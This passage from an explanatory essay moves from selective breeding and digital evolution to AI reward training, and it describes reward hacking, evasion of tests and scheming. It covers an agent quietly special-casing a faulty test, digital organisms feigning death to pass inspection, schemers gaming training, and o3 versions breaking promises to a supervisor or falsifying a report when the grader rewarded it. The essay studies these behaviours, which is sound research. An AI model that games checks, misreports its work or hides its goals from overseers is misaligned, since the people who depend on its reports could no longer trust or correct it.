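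The same genes often affect several traits. The evolutionary biologist Russell Lande extended the equation to cover this:

Δz = Gβ.

Δz lists the change in each trait's average, and β lists how strongly selection acts directly on each trait. The matrix G contains the genetic variance of each trait and the genetic covariance of each pair of traits. It has the same role as the metric M in Frank's equation.

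Suppose two traits each have a genetic variance of 1, with a covariance of 0.6, and the breeder selects on the first trait alone. Then β = (1, 0), and

Δz = (1 × 1 + 0.6 × 0, 0.6 × 1 + 1 × 0) = (1, 0.6).

The second trait rises by 0.6 for every 1.0 the first rises, even if the breeder never measures the second. To hold the second trait constant, the breeder has to select against it with a strength of 0.6. That gives Δz = (0.64, 0), so preventing the side effect reduces progress on the first trait by 36%.

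The same arithmetic applies to a breeder who wants the second trait but can measure only the first. In Sober's terms, there is "selection for" the measured trait but only "selection of" the intended one.

Behaviours of a neural network can be linked through shared parameters, much as traits can be linked through shared genes. If the gradients of two behaviours are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), a small step along the first gradient raises the second behaviour by 0.6 for every 1.0 it raises the first. This is one way that narrow training of a language model could have side effects.

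### Mice bred to run

In 1993 Theodore Garland's group bought 224 mice from a genetically varied stock, and later divided their descendants into eight lines. In each generation, young mice spend six days in cages with a running wheel attached. In four lines, the researchers breed from the male and female who ran furthest in each family on days five and six. In the other four, the controls, they choose parents at random. *How to run far* (Garland, Kelly and colleagues, 2010) reports that by generation 43 the selected lines were running 2.85 times as far per day as the controls.

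The researchers wanted mice that would run a lot by choice, and they got them. But distance is speed multiplied by time, and the two sexes increased it in different ways:

| Selected mice compared with controls | Females | Males |
|---|---|---|
| Distance per day | 2.79 times | 2.91 times |
| Average speed | 2.45 times | 2.02 times |
| Time spent running | 1.17 times | 1.52 times |

The score determined how far the mice would run, but not how they would do it. The four selected lines did not differ detectably in distance, but they did differ in speed and in time spent running, and the faster lines tended to run for less of the day. In two of the lines, selection even favoured a rare gene variant that halves the muscle in the hind legs, and every mouse in one of those lines now has it.

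Belke and Garland (2007), in *A Brief Opportunity to Run Does Not Function as a Reinforcer*, tested whether these mice simply want to run more. Females from generation 41 had to press a lever to unlock the wheel. When a press unlocked the wheel for 30 minutes, 12 of 15 selected mice and 15 of 16 controls completed a session of 20 runs. When a press unlocked it for 90 seconds, 15 controls still completed the final session, but only 2 selected mice did.

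The selected mice had clearly learned what the lever did. In the first session after the runs became shorter, they still earned an average of about 14 of the 20 runs, excluding one mouse that never pressed. By the last few sessions, the average had fallen to between six and nine. Most of the mice apparently did not find a 90-second run worth the effort of pressing the lever.

Belke and Garland suggest that breeding changed how the value of a run depends on its length. They use the formula

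v = c(1 − e^(−λd)),

where v is the value of a run of length d, c is the most that any run can be worth, and λ sets how quickly the value approaches c. With invented numbers, a control mouse with λ = 1 per minute would find a 90-second run worth 78% of the maximum. A selected mouse with λ = 0.05 would find it worth 7%, and would need 30 minutes to reach 78%. The breeders had scored running over two whole days, so a taste for long runs would have helped a mouse more than a taste for short ones. Another possibility is that selected mice need longer to reach the speed they prefer.

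Other evidence points to a change in motivation. Rhodes, Gammie and Garland (2005), in *Neurobiology of Mice Selected for High Voluntary Wheel-running Activity*, concluded that the major changes appear to be in the brain and not in the capacity for exercise. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Brain study shows some animals crave exercise* reports that when researchers denied the selected mice a wheel, extreme activity appeared in brain regions that also become active in rats deprived of cocaine or nicotine. Selected mice are also more active than controls in cages without a wheel, so whatever drives them does not seem to be specific to wheels.

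This is unusually good evidence that selection on behaviour can change what an animal finds rewarding. It also shows how little we can learn about that change from the behaviour alone. Anyone who had seen only the daily running totals would have predicted that the selected mice would work harder for a run of any length, but they did not work harder for short runs.

The breeding had many side effects. The selected mice are smaller and leaner than the controls, with larger hearts and altered dopamine signalling, and they differ in nest building and in some tests of anxiety. In *Selective Breeding for Voluntary Wheel-Running Behavior in Mice*, Whitehead, Schwartz and colleagues (2026) housed 100 pairs from generation 97 together for life, without wheels, to test whether the selected mice die sooner or wean fewer pups. They found no significant difference between selected and control lines in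 either measure. With only four lines of each kind, the study could have missed a modest reduction in either.

The replicate lines are needed to identify side effects. In small populations, chance alone makes some gene variants common, a process called *genetic drift*. Whitehead and colleagues found that reproduction differed among the control lines and also among the selected lines. A breeder with only one line of each kind could easily have mistaken such a difference for an effect of selection.

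### Hens selected by the cage

Hens that share a cage may peck one another to death. A farmer who breeds from the hens that lay the most eggs can make this worse, because a hen may lay more by harming her neighbours.

Suppose an aggressive hen lays 10 more eggs a year than a gentle one, but makes each of her eight cage-mates lay 3 fewer. She has the best record in the cage, so a breeder who scores hens individually will choose her. But her cage-mates together lay 24 fewer eggs, so the cage's total falls by 14. Once all nine hens are aggressive, each lays 14 fewer eggs than a hen in an all-gentle cage.

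*Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding* explains that geneticists separate a gene's *direct* effect on the animal that carries it from its *associative* effect on the animals around it. A hen's individual egg count includes her direct effect but not the harm she does to other hens.

In 1982 William Muir began an experiment that scored hens by group instead. Each cage held a family of hens with the same father, and the breeder kept or rejected the whole family according to how the group did (Muir 1996, *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*). If an aggressive hen's cage-mates laid fewer eggs or died because of her, that now counted against her own family. Annual mortality in the shared cages fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth. By then it was similar to the mortality of unselected hens that lived alone, according to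 *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects*, a review of this kind of breeding.

Deaths seem to have fallen because the hens pecked less, not just because they survived pecking better. *Improving animal well-being through genetic selection* (Muir and Craig, 1998) reports much less feather pecking and cannibalism than in a control strain, with no loss of productivity. The hens no longer needed their beaks trimmed.

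The trade magazine Better Farming reports that 20% of hens from a less aggressive US Department of Agriculture line died by 54 weeks of age in shared cages, compared with 89% of commercial hens. The two stocks may differ in many ways besides the method of selection, so the whole gap cannot be attributed to that method.

*The prospects of selection for social genetic effects* reports that selecting whole groups of flour beetles for larger or smaller populations changed population size in both directions, while selecting individuals did not. In the small plant *Arabidopsis*, leaf area responded to group selection but not to individual selection. Individual selection can therefore fail even when the breeder measures the right trait, because the best individual in a group may have succeeded by harming the others.

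### Tame foxes

In 1959 the Russian geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began to breed silver foxes for friendliness towards people, to simulate domestication. He and his successors tested hundreds of foxes and bred the tamest. *Being a Dog*, a review of the domestication process, reports that the foxes became tamer and had far less of the stress hormone cortisol in their blood than unselected foxes. Over the decades the researchers also documented physical changes like those in dogs.

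Those physical changes made the experiment famous. Since Darwin, biologists have noticed that domesticated mammals tend to share features such as shorter snouts and patchy coats, and some call this a *domestication syndrome*. If selection for tameness alone produced all of these features, the foxes would be a dramatic example of the covariances in Lande's equation.

But Belyaev did not start with wild animals. *Fear and Foxes* reports that his foxes descended from Canadian stock, which fur farmers on Prince Edward Island had bred for beautiful fur and for the ability to reproduce in captivity. Some of the supposed side effects of tameness may therefore have predated the experiment.

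Skull measurements support this suspicion. *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes* compared wild foxes, unselected farm foxes and foxes from the tame line. All three groups differed in skull shape, but the two farmed groups differed less from each other than either did from the wild foxes. The samples were small, and the paper presents its results as preliminary. The results suggest that most of the change in the skull came before 1959, though some may have come with selection for tameness.

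The syndrome itself is also in doubt. *The taming of the neural crest* reviewed the evidence across domesticated mammals and found that dogs show all the features, but most species show only some. *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* proposes that the features occur together because reproduction changes under domestication. Tameness would then be one of the features, not the cause of the others.

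None of this casts doubt on the tameness Belyaev selected for, but it leaves open what makes a fox tame. Biologists have variously described tameness in domesticated animals as less fear, less aggression, a weaker response to stress in general, or a stronger liking for company. One has suggested that domesticated animals are calmer partly because they see and hear less well. A fox with any of these traits might let a stranger approach, and so be chosen to breed. But foxes with different traits would behave differently from one another if the stranger hurt them, or if they had to live without people.

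### "You get what you screen for"

Protein engineers use selection to improve enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions. In *directed evolution*, they randomly change a gene, produce the resulting enzyme variants in microbes, test them and repeat the process with the best. Their best-known rule is that you get what you screen for.

In the first demonstration, in 1993, the rule worked in the engineers' favour. *Directed evolution of enzymes at the crossroads of tradition and innovation* describes how Chen and Arnold sought a version of the enzyme subtilisin E that would work in an environment it never encounters in nature. They screened about 4,000 variants for activity in that environment and found improved ones. Most of the helpful mutations were in flexible loops on the enzyme's surface, not at the site where the reaction takes place. Their effects did not simply add up, so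 nobody could have predicted the best combination by testing the mutations one at a time.

Early screens often relied on signs that were easy to see, such as a change of colour in a colony of bacteria on a plate, or a clear halo where the enzyme had digested the material around the colony. A halo is a good sign of activity, but it is only a proxy for a better enzyme. A colony's total activity is the amount of enzyme multiplied by the activity of each molecule, so a mutation that doubles the amount can score as well as one that doubles each molecule's activity. An engineer who wants a faster enzyme has to measure the amount too. The material on the plate can also mislead if it is only a convenient substitute for the substance the enzyme will digest in use.

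### Simulated organisms

The most striking failures come from *digital evolution*, in which programs copy themselves with random changes and a computer selects among them. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts from the researchers involved.

Karl Sims wanted to evolve virtual creatures that could walk, and scored them by average speed over ten simulated seconds. The creatures evolved to be tall and rigid, and scored well by falling over. Some turned somersaults to travel further. Sims fixed this by letting each creature settle on the ground before the scoring began.

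Fixing a score can create a new loophole. Peter Krcah bred creatures to jump and scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached, which rewarded tall towers that never moved. He then scored them by how far the lowest block of the body rose from the ground. Scores increased nearly tenfold because a creature evolved with a heavy head on top of a long pole. It kicked its foot loose and fell head first, and the foot swung high into the air.

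Software has produced similar results. GenProg repairs faulty code by evolving changes to it and scoring each version by how many tests it passes. One set of tests checked whether a sorting program's output was in order. GenProg found a version that always returned an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. In another experiment, the score compared a program's output with correct answers stored in files. One variant deleted the files, after which it and all its competitors received perfect scores.

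In each of these cases the score itself was wrong, since an ideal scorer would have rejected a falling tower or an empty list. Selection can also fail when the score is right. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune tried to evolve networks that could learn which foods were poisonous, and correctly scored them on whether they ate the food and left the poison. But the two always alternated, so the best networks ignored the item in front of them and did the opposite of whatever had last been rewarded. This is the same problem as in CoinRun, and it had the same kind of solution: the researchers put the items in random order so that the trick no longer worked.

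Charles Ofria's experiment is the most relevant to testing AI. His digital organisms could speed up their own copying by performing certain tasks, and he wanted to prevent them from evolving to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system measured the mutant's rate of copying in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it copied itself faster than its parent.

At first the replication rates stayed level, as Ofria intended, but later they began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs, so they appeared dead in the test but copied themselves quickly everywhere else.

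Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment. This helped, but the organisms now performed the tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had an even chance of passing the test and could still benefit from the tasks afterwards. Ofria solved the problem by following each family line in the normal environment and deleting any organism that copied itself faster than its ancestors.

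These organisms did not know that anyone was testing them. The test removed the fast copiers it could detect, leaving only those that looked slow. So a system that behaves differently in testing and in use is not necessarily hiding a goal. A developer who repeatedly discards the models that fail a test may also be selecting for passing that test, whatever the models do elsewhere.

The collection can't be used to estimate how often digital evolution goes wrong like this. Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for surprising stories, received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes as a "greatest hits". Nobody counted the experiments that went as planned, so the same stories could have come from a field in which one project in five goes wrong, or one in five thousand. Some of the anecdotes are also successes, in which evolution found better solutions than the researchers had thought possible.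 Many of the failures were easy to fix once somebody looked at what the organisms were doing. Looking was necessary in Krcah's experiment, because the numbers alone looked like a great success.

### How closely the score tracks the goal, and for how long

Most of the programmes described here improved the trait they measured, although individual selection failed in the beetles and in *Arabidopsis*. Whether an improvement also gave people what they wanted depended first on how closely the measured trait was related to the intended one. For Garland's mice the two were nearly identical, since the aim was more wheel running and the score counted wheel turns. Muir brought the score closer to the goal by counting the harm a hen did to others. With Sims's first creatures, the relation failed as soon as a body evolved that could score well by falling.

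Success also depends on how long selection continues. Sims later evolved swimmers, some of which reached impossible speeds by twitching small body parts fast enough to cause errors in the simulated physics. Suppose that each generation adds 1 unit to a creature's real swimming speed and 0.1 to the speed it gets from such errors. After ten generations it scores 11, of which 91% is real speed. If the useful genetic variation then runs out but the speed from errors keeps growing at the same rate, another hundred generations raise the score to 21, with all of the gain coming from errors and real speed still at 10.

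The mice show that the relation between two traits can change. Their daily running distance stopped increasing somewhere between generations 17 and 25, although the researchers kept selecting. At generation 68, Hiramatsu, Careau and Garland (2024) crossed two of the selected lines to try to restart progress, in case each had lost different useful genes (*Can a Hybrid Line Break a Selection Limit on Behavioral Evolution*). The first hybrids ran further than the average of their parent lines, but after nine more generations of selection most of that advantage had gone, and the hybrids had not broken the limit.

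The likely reason is a conflict between speed and time. The estimated genetic correlation between them was +0.49 in the original population, though the estimate was too uncertain to exclude zero. It was −0.86 in one of the selected lines and −0.58 in the hybrids. If both traits have a genetic variance of 1, and selection for distance acts equally on each, Lande's equation gives each a response of 1 plus the correlation, which is 1.49 for the original population but only 0.14 for the selected line. The hybrids, at 0.42, should still have made some progress, so the correlation may not be the whole explanation, but it is hard to be sure with only one hybrid line.

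Geneticists expect such a change under long selection. Gene variants that improve both speed and time spread early, until every animal has them and they no longer contribute variation. Variants that improve one at the expense of the other remain, and selection on distance has little effect on them.

The same could happen between a score and an intended goal. Changes that improve both would spread first, and the remaining changes would increasingly be ones that raise the score without helping the goal, or while harming it. A breeder or trainer who finds a strong correlation at the start would therefore have to measure it again after selection has changed the animals or models.

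## Which motives does reward training favour?

In the breeding programmes and the digital evolution experiments, anything that raised the score tended to spread, whether or not people had wanted it. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, apply this reasoning to an AI's motives. They ask which motives make an AI behave in ways that cause training to strengthen those motives.

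### How a motive gains influence

Mallen and Shlegeris use the term *cognitive pattern* for any computation inside an AI that affects its actions. A simple one might make a robot reach for any rubbish nearby. A pattern has a lot of influence if the AI would often act differently without it. Reinforcement learning strengthens the computations that led to well-rewarded actions, so a pattern gains influence when the behaviour it causes gets more reward than the alternatives.

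In this model, a motive is a pattern that favours whatever actions the AI expects to bring about a certain outcome. The idea helps predict behaviour, especially in new situations, and does not require the network to have a separate part that represents the goal.

Their main example is a coding agent. Its reward for each task is the number of tests its program passes plus a score from a *reward model*, another AI that judges the work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one of a task's ten tests is faulty and requires an answer that contradicts the user's instructions. An agent that follows the instructions passes nine tests, reports the failure and gets 4 out of 5 from the reward model, for a total of 13. An agent that adds a special case to pass the faulty test, and doesn't mention it, passes all ten and gets 5 from the reward model, for a total of 15.

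Suppose the agent makes eight attempts at the task and adds the special case in two of them. The average reward is 13.5. GRPO compares each attempt with the group's average, so it strengthens whatever led to the two attempts with the special case and weakens whatever led to the six honest ones. If none of the eight had included the special case, all would have scored 13 and training would have changed nothing. Mallen and Shlegeris think many current models finish training without learning certain ways to cheat because they never tried them.

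### Three kinds of motive that score equally well

Several motives could lead the agent to add the special case. A *fitness-seeker* wants reward itself, or something closely tied to it, such as keeping its influence over the AI's behaviour. A schemer earns reward so that its motives survive until it can pursue something else, such as making a vast number of paperclips. Or the agent may have a patchwork of narrower motives (Mallen and Shlegeris call it a "kludge"), such as passing every test and pleasing whoever reads the report.

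| Motive | Reason to add the special case | Reward | Likely behaviour after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do what the user asked | none | 13 | does what users ask |
| Get reward | it raises the score | 15 | does what it thinks a grader would reward |
| Make paperclips in the long run | a high score helps it survive training | 15 | seeks power when it safely can |
| Pass tests and please readers | it makes another test pass | 15 | depends on which motives the situation triggers |

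The last three motives produce the same behaviour here, so which one training favours depends on inductive bias, and the earlier arguments about simplicity and counting goals apply. Mallen and Shlegeris add that a schemer needs some extra reasoning to keep track of the fact that reward is only a means to an end. If that reasoning never changes the schemer's behaviour in training, it may be lost through disuse, leaving an AI that simply wants reward.

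Schemers may also lose influence because they have other ways to get what they want. A schemer could lose influence by trying to copy itself out of the company's computers, or by mistaking a trap set by its developers for a real opportunity.

The patchwork is weak on unfamiliar tasks. If an agent has no narrow motive suited to a new kind of task but can work out what would score well, wanting reward will make it do well immediately, so training strengthens that general motive. Over many kinds of task, this could favour fitness-seeking or scheming over a patchwork. But developers may use only a few kinds of reward, such as tests and one reward model, in which case a patchwork with one motive for each would be enough. Motives can also depend on the setting. Mallen and Shlegeris cite an Anthropic experiment in which a model cheated on coding tasks but behaved well in ordinary conversation.

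### When the reward is flawed

The agent that does what the user asked scores lower only because the scoring contains mistakes. If all ten tests were correct and the reward model did not penalise candour, this agent would also score 15, and the scores would not lead training to weaken its motive.

Such mistakes are common. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that its developers merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories while training a system on many public and private environments. One environment's feedback included the names of hidden tests, and another left the correct solution in the project's version history. Some faults made tasks impossible rather than allowing cheating. The developers found many of the faults only after the system had begun trying to maximise its reward.

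A model that starts with good motives may still learn to cheat. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), versions of gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, went through character training and then reinforcement learning on coding tasks with exploitable rewards. Researchers tested them on new tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating or writing special cases. The character training did not prevent cheating. This is evidence about the models' behaviour, and they may still have kept some of their trained values in other settings.

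Mallen and Shlegeris leave open the possibility that a model trained on flawed rewards will still have the intended motive. Training rarely brings behaviour to the highest possible reward, and much of a model's behaviour still comes from pretraining. The intended motive could also remain dominant while a few minor motives lead the model to cheat where cheating earns more reward.

Training could also increase cheating by changing what an agent believes, without changing its motive. If an agent wants to please its developers but loses reward for refusing to write special cases, it might come to believe that the developers want special cases. It would then cheat as often as an agent that wants reward. But if someone convinced both agents that the developers disapprove, only the one that wants to please them would stop.

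### Other things a fitness-seeker could want

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that anyone who finds reward-seeking plausible should also take some closely related motives seriously. An AI might care about its reward for a whole task, called an *episode*, or only about the *return* on its current action. The return is the sum of later rewards, with more distant ones counting for less:

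Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is the discount factor. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 2 that arrives ten steps later adds only 0.70 to the return, less than an immediate reward of 1. An AI that wanted the highest total would wait for the 2, while one that wanted the best return on its current action would take the 1. Language models usually get a single reward at the end of an episode, in which case both motives lead to the same behaviour.

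A *deployment influence-seeker* wants its own motives to guide the AI that developers deploy, even if this means giving up reward. Developers could distinguish it from a reward-seeker with an "honest test", truthfully offering the AI a high reward for doing something harmful in a sealed-off environment. A reward-seeker accepts, even if it expects the developers to retrain it afterwards, whereas an influence-seeker refuses because it does not want retraining to remove its motives. A schemer would probably refuse for the same reason. The test works only if the AI believes the offer, which it may not.

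Developers are part of the selection process because they decide which models to retrain and which to release. If they keep removing whatever misbehaviour they notice, they will remove most reward-seekers, but influence-seekers and schemers are better at passing inspection. Redwood Research therefore expects careless selection against visible faults to favour motives that are harder to detect. Ofria's digital organisms, which had no motives, passed a similar inspection by appearing dead in the test environment.

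Real motives would probably be mixed. An AI that mostly wants reward but also has some concern for its users might behave better once it believes nobody is grading it. If it also has a slight desire for long-term power, it might behave worse in the same situation.

### How reflection and culture could change motives

The model assumes that selection during training determines what an AI wants. Mallen has since called reflection the most important thing the model leaves out, and thinks reflection might be the main source of AI motives. An AI that wants a high reward for its current task may have to decide what that means when there is no grader, and its answer could be hard to predict. Any long-term aims it has may also prevail over short-term ones, because an AI with long-term aims has more reason to preserve them.

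This account also leaves out culture. Many human desires come from what people teach one another and not from the selection of genes. AI systems that share a memory or read one another's work could also pass on motives. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (May 2026) warns that an ambitious aim might need to arise in only one copy of a model to spread to the others. It gives a real example of a trait spreading this way, a period when xAI's chatbot Grok often called itself MechaHitler on X. Motives that training never favoured could therefore become common after release, and tests done beforehand would not find them.

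Mallen and Shlegeris also acknowledge that the order of events in training can matter. If an agent loses reward for a cheat early in training, it may never try a subtler version that would have worked. Their model is based on which motives would do best in a typical episode, so it can't represent such a history.

### A mathematical model of reward-seeking

Mallen and Shlegeris's argument that varied training favours general motives has a mathematical form in *Physics of RL* (2026), a deliberately simple model of reinforcement learning. It divides a model's attempts at a task into those in which it reasons about what will be rewarded and those in which it relies on skills specific to the task. Let p be the share of attempts that use reward-seeking, a the average reward of those attempts, and b the average reward of the rest. The expected reward is

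R = pa + (1 − p)b.

All three quantities lie between 0 and 1, and each depends on a parameter that training can adjust freely. For p, the parameter is z, with p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). In the simplest case, where training follows the gradient of R,

dz/dt = p(1 − p)(a − b), and so dp/dt = p²(1 − p)²(a − b).

This resembles the *replicator equation*, dp/dt = p(1 − p)(a − b), which biologists use to describe how a type with fitness a replaces a type with fitness b. In both equations, reward-seeking spreads if a is larger than b. The training equation has an extra factor of p(1 − p), which makes a rare strategy spread even more slowly than in a biological population, because the model seldom tries it.

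The difference a − b is the *skill gap*. It changes during training because the model improves at each approach, and improves faster at the one it uses more. *Learnability* is how fast the model improves at an approach with practice. In a single environment, reward-seeking can win if it starts with an advantage and the task-specific skill improves slowly. It can also win from an equal start if the model gets good at it very quickly.

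The number of environments matters because of *transfer*, the extent to which learning in one environment carries over to others. This example simplifies the equations and uses numbers that are not in the original. Suppose all the learnabilities equal 1, and reward-seeking appears in one attempt in 1,000. It earns 0.6 on average, while the task-specific skill earns 0.4. With one environment, the task-specific skill catches up before reward-seeking has spread noticeably.

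Now suppose there are N such environments, and that the habit of thinking about the grader transfers fully between them while the task-specific skills do not transfer at all. Training in each environment then strengthens the habit in all the others. 1/p starts at 1,000 and, while p is small, falls at a rate of N(a − b). The skill gap adds up to about 0.33 before the task-specific skill catches up, so reward-seeking can take over if N is at least about 1,000/0.33, or roughly 3,000 environments. If reward-seeking had started in only one attempt in 10,000, it would have needed about 30,000 environments.

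*Physics of RL* similarly finds that the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments it needs. This pattern also appeared in simulations where the environments differed, provided that reward-seeking gave an advantage on average and transferred at least as well as the task-specific skills. That condition is essential. In the example above, if the task-specific skills also transferred fully, they would catch up N times as fast, and the extra environments would not help reward-seeking.

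Nobody has established how well the two approaches transfer in real training. The model also assumes that getting better at a task without thinking about the grader does nothing to improve reward-seeking attempts at it. This is unrealistic, since knowing what a test requires is little use to someone who can't write the program. The model treats every attempt as either reward-seeking or not, and assumes that both approaches could eventually earn the maximum reward. One reader objected that reasoning about the grader has a drawback, so training might improve the task-specific skill instead. The reader also pointed out that good transfer is not enough to define reward-seeking, since arithmetic probably transfers well too.

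Researchers could test the model by training a small language model to reason about rewards in some fraction of its attempts, measuring the skill gap and the transfer, and checking whether a smaller fraction is enough when there are more environments. The claim that starting frequency matters already has some support. *SimHack* (2026) cites earlier evidence that the initial frequency of reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in the reward, helps predict when it will appear in at least half of a language model's attempts. But reward hacking can also come from a narrow habit, so this evidence supports the general dynamics more than the prediction about reward-seeking.

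### Changing what a model believes about its grader

OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, have developed a more direct way to measure reward-seeking. They measure how much a model's behaviour changes when its beliefs about what the grader rewards change (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*). This measurement cannot distinguish an AI that wants reward for its own sake from one that earns reward for some other purpose, because both would respond to such a change.

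An easier way to test for reward-seeking is to tell the model in its prompt what the grader rewards, and this sometimes works. In one test, a user asked for an odd number, but the prompt also contained stray data describing a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4. But capable models may recognise such a prompt as a test and do what they think the testers want. Reading a model's written reasoning is also unreliable. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two versions of OpenAI's o3 model mentioned the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but acted on the grader's preferences in 39–42%.

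Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the model's beliefs by further training. They trained two copies of the model, each on about 9,200 invented documents, such as news articles, memos and textbooks. One copy's documents described a world in which OpenAI's grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to build lists in the programming language Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Neither set showed an AI acting on the preferences, so the copies had no such behaviour to imitate.

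The researchers then gave both copies the same programming tasks. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, OpenAI's summary of the work, the *grader gap* is

grader gap = rate(G prefers f, D prefers not-f) − rate(G prefers not-f, D prefers f).

G is the grader, D is the user or another authority, and f is a feature such as list comprehensions. The rate is the share of a copy's programs that have the feature. If one copy used comprehensions in 90% of its programs and the other in 20%, the grader gap would be 70 percentage points. The gap would be negative for a model that followed users instead, and near zero for one that ignored both.

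The experiment includes the second authority because a helpful model might otherwise infer that users want whatever the grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues saw this kind of inference in early trials. After they trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership and then gave it documents in which European Union law favoured comprehensions, the model concluded that the leadership must support EU law and started to use comprehensions. When the two authorities conflict, a shift towards the grader's choice is much harder to explain as an attempt to please the other authority.

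### Does the measurement work?

Højmark and colleagues first tested their method on models whose motives they had chosen. They trained three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. For example, when the grader's preference conflicted with the users', the version trained to please the grader had a gap of 81 points in the grader's favour.

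On three other sets of tasks, however, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to weak training, since the original model already favoured the grader and this version had learned its role less thoroughly than the others. They may be right, because this version did lean more towards users than the original model had. But it also makes a result near zero hard to interpret.

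They then tested two models that Redwood Research had trained separately to cheat. The models were rewarded whenever their programs passed a set of tests, and had learned to edit the test files. The grader gap on list comprehensions, averaged over conflicts with users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law, rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version that cheated. Kimi K2.5's gap rose only from 2 to 15. Redwood Research had already noticed that Kimi K2.5 adopted cheating less readily.

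The documents did not mention test files, so a fixed habit of editing them would not explain why the models changed their programming style. As it learned to cheat, gpt-oss-120b apparently became more inclined to do whatever it believed the grader rewarded. We would expect this if training had strengthened a general motive as well as a particular trick.

### Reward-seeking during o3's training

The main experiment used four versions of o3 that OpenAI had saved at different stages of its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. For each version, Højmark and colleagues trained 36 copies, one for every combination of three programming features, six pairs of authorities and two directions of conflict. They tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

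On average, the later versions favoured the grader more strongly in every conflict that involved it. In conflicts between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, behaviour changed much less. If the later versions had simply absorbed the documents better, their behaviour in those conflicts should have changed by a similar amount. The trend towards the grader was clear on short Python tasks, but mixed on a set of longer programming exercises and on tasks that included a moral dilemma.

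The researchers also tested whether the model's honesty depended on its beliefs about the grader. They used new documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty, or the reverse. In the test, the model needed a tool to complete a program but could access it only by promising a supervisor not to use it.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
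|---|---|---|---|
| early in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version already broke its promise at about the higher rate before it saw any of the documents, so they did not teach it to lie. Its lying nearly stopped when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and continued when it believed the opposite. A second test, in which the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying a report to a regulator, gave a similar result.

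A developer who tested only the copy with the 9% rate might have concluded that it valued keeping promises. The other copy's behaviour shows how much of that honesty depended on a belief about the grader. A patchwork of fixed habits would not explain so large a difference, but one that included a tendency to follow the grader in coding tasks could. The experiment also does not test the prediction that varied environments encourage reward-seeking, because the researchers did not compare training runs with different numbers of environments.

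These results come from a single training run, and most of the tasks were short. Further training on documents can also change a model in unintended ways. Højmark and colleagues usually trained only one copy per setting, though when they repeated one setting five times on a smaller model, the final rates stayed between 82% and 86%. According to their forum post, *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, they released the documents publicly, but no independent replication appears to have come out by early December 2026.

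The results also do not show how the released version of o3 behaves, because safety training may have changed how it responds to its beliefs about graders. Other evidence suggests the issue is not unique to o3. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that during training, Claude Fable 5 increasingly distinguished environments it could exploit from those it could not. When the researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward.

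## Can AI trainers aim better than evolution did?

Unlike evolution, an AI trainer can choose the situations, explain the goal in words and test the result before anyone relies on it.

### Separating the goal from its proxies

A trainer who suspects that an AI is learning a proxy for the intended goal can create situations in which the two require different actions, and reward only the actions that serve the goal. This is the simplest method available, and Langosco and colleagues used it when they moved the coin in 2% of CoinRun levels.

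Ruling out rules that follow the wrong feature takes surprisingly little data. Suppose a trainer can list a million features of a level, such as the shape of the ground or the colour of the sky, and in each level randomly makes each one point towards the coin or away from it. A rule that follows one of these features succeeds in half of the levels on average. The chance that a particular feature points to the coin in all of 30 levels is about one in a billion, so the chance that any of the million does is about one in a thousand. As with the PAC bound, a real network would need more levels.

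The hard part is listing the features to vary, because a trainer can only vary those that somebody has thought of. Even when the coin is placed at random, it is always round and yellow, and touching it always ends the level. An agent that pursued round yellow things, or anything that ended the level, would succeed every time. The trainer could add yellow gems and other ways to finish, but these have features of their own.

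This method also cannot rule out one well-known proxy, which is whatever the grader rewards. Correcting faulty tests removes a way to earn reward without doing the job, but a model that aims only to pass the corrected tests still scores as well as any other. Højmark and colleagues therefore had to change what o3 believed about its grader.

### Explaining the goal in words

Trainers can also use examples and documents. Suppose a coding agent earns a reward for leaving a failing test in place instead of deleting it. The agent might learn never to delete tests, never to delete files, or never to hide a fault from the user. All three rules fit the reward. If the trainer also writes documents explaining that deleting the test would hide a fault from the user, the agent is more likely to learn the third rule and follow it even in tasks that have no tests. Written explanations can therefore help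 with proxies nobody has listed, because the trainer describes the goal directly instead of excluding each alternative.

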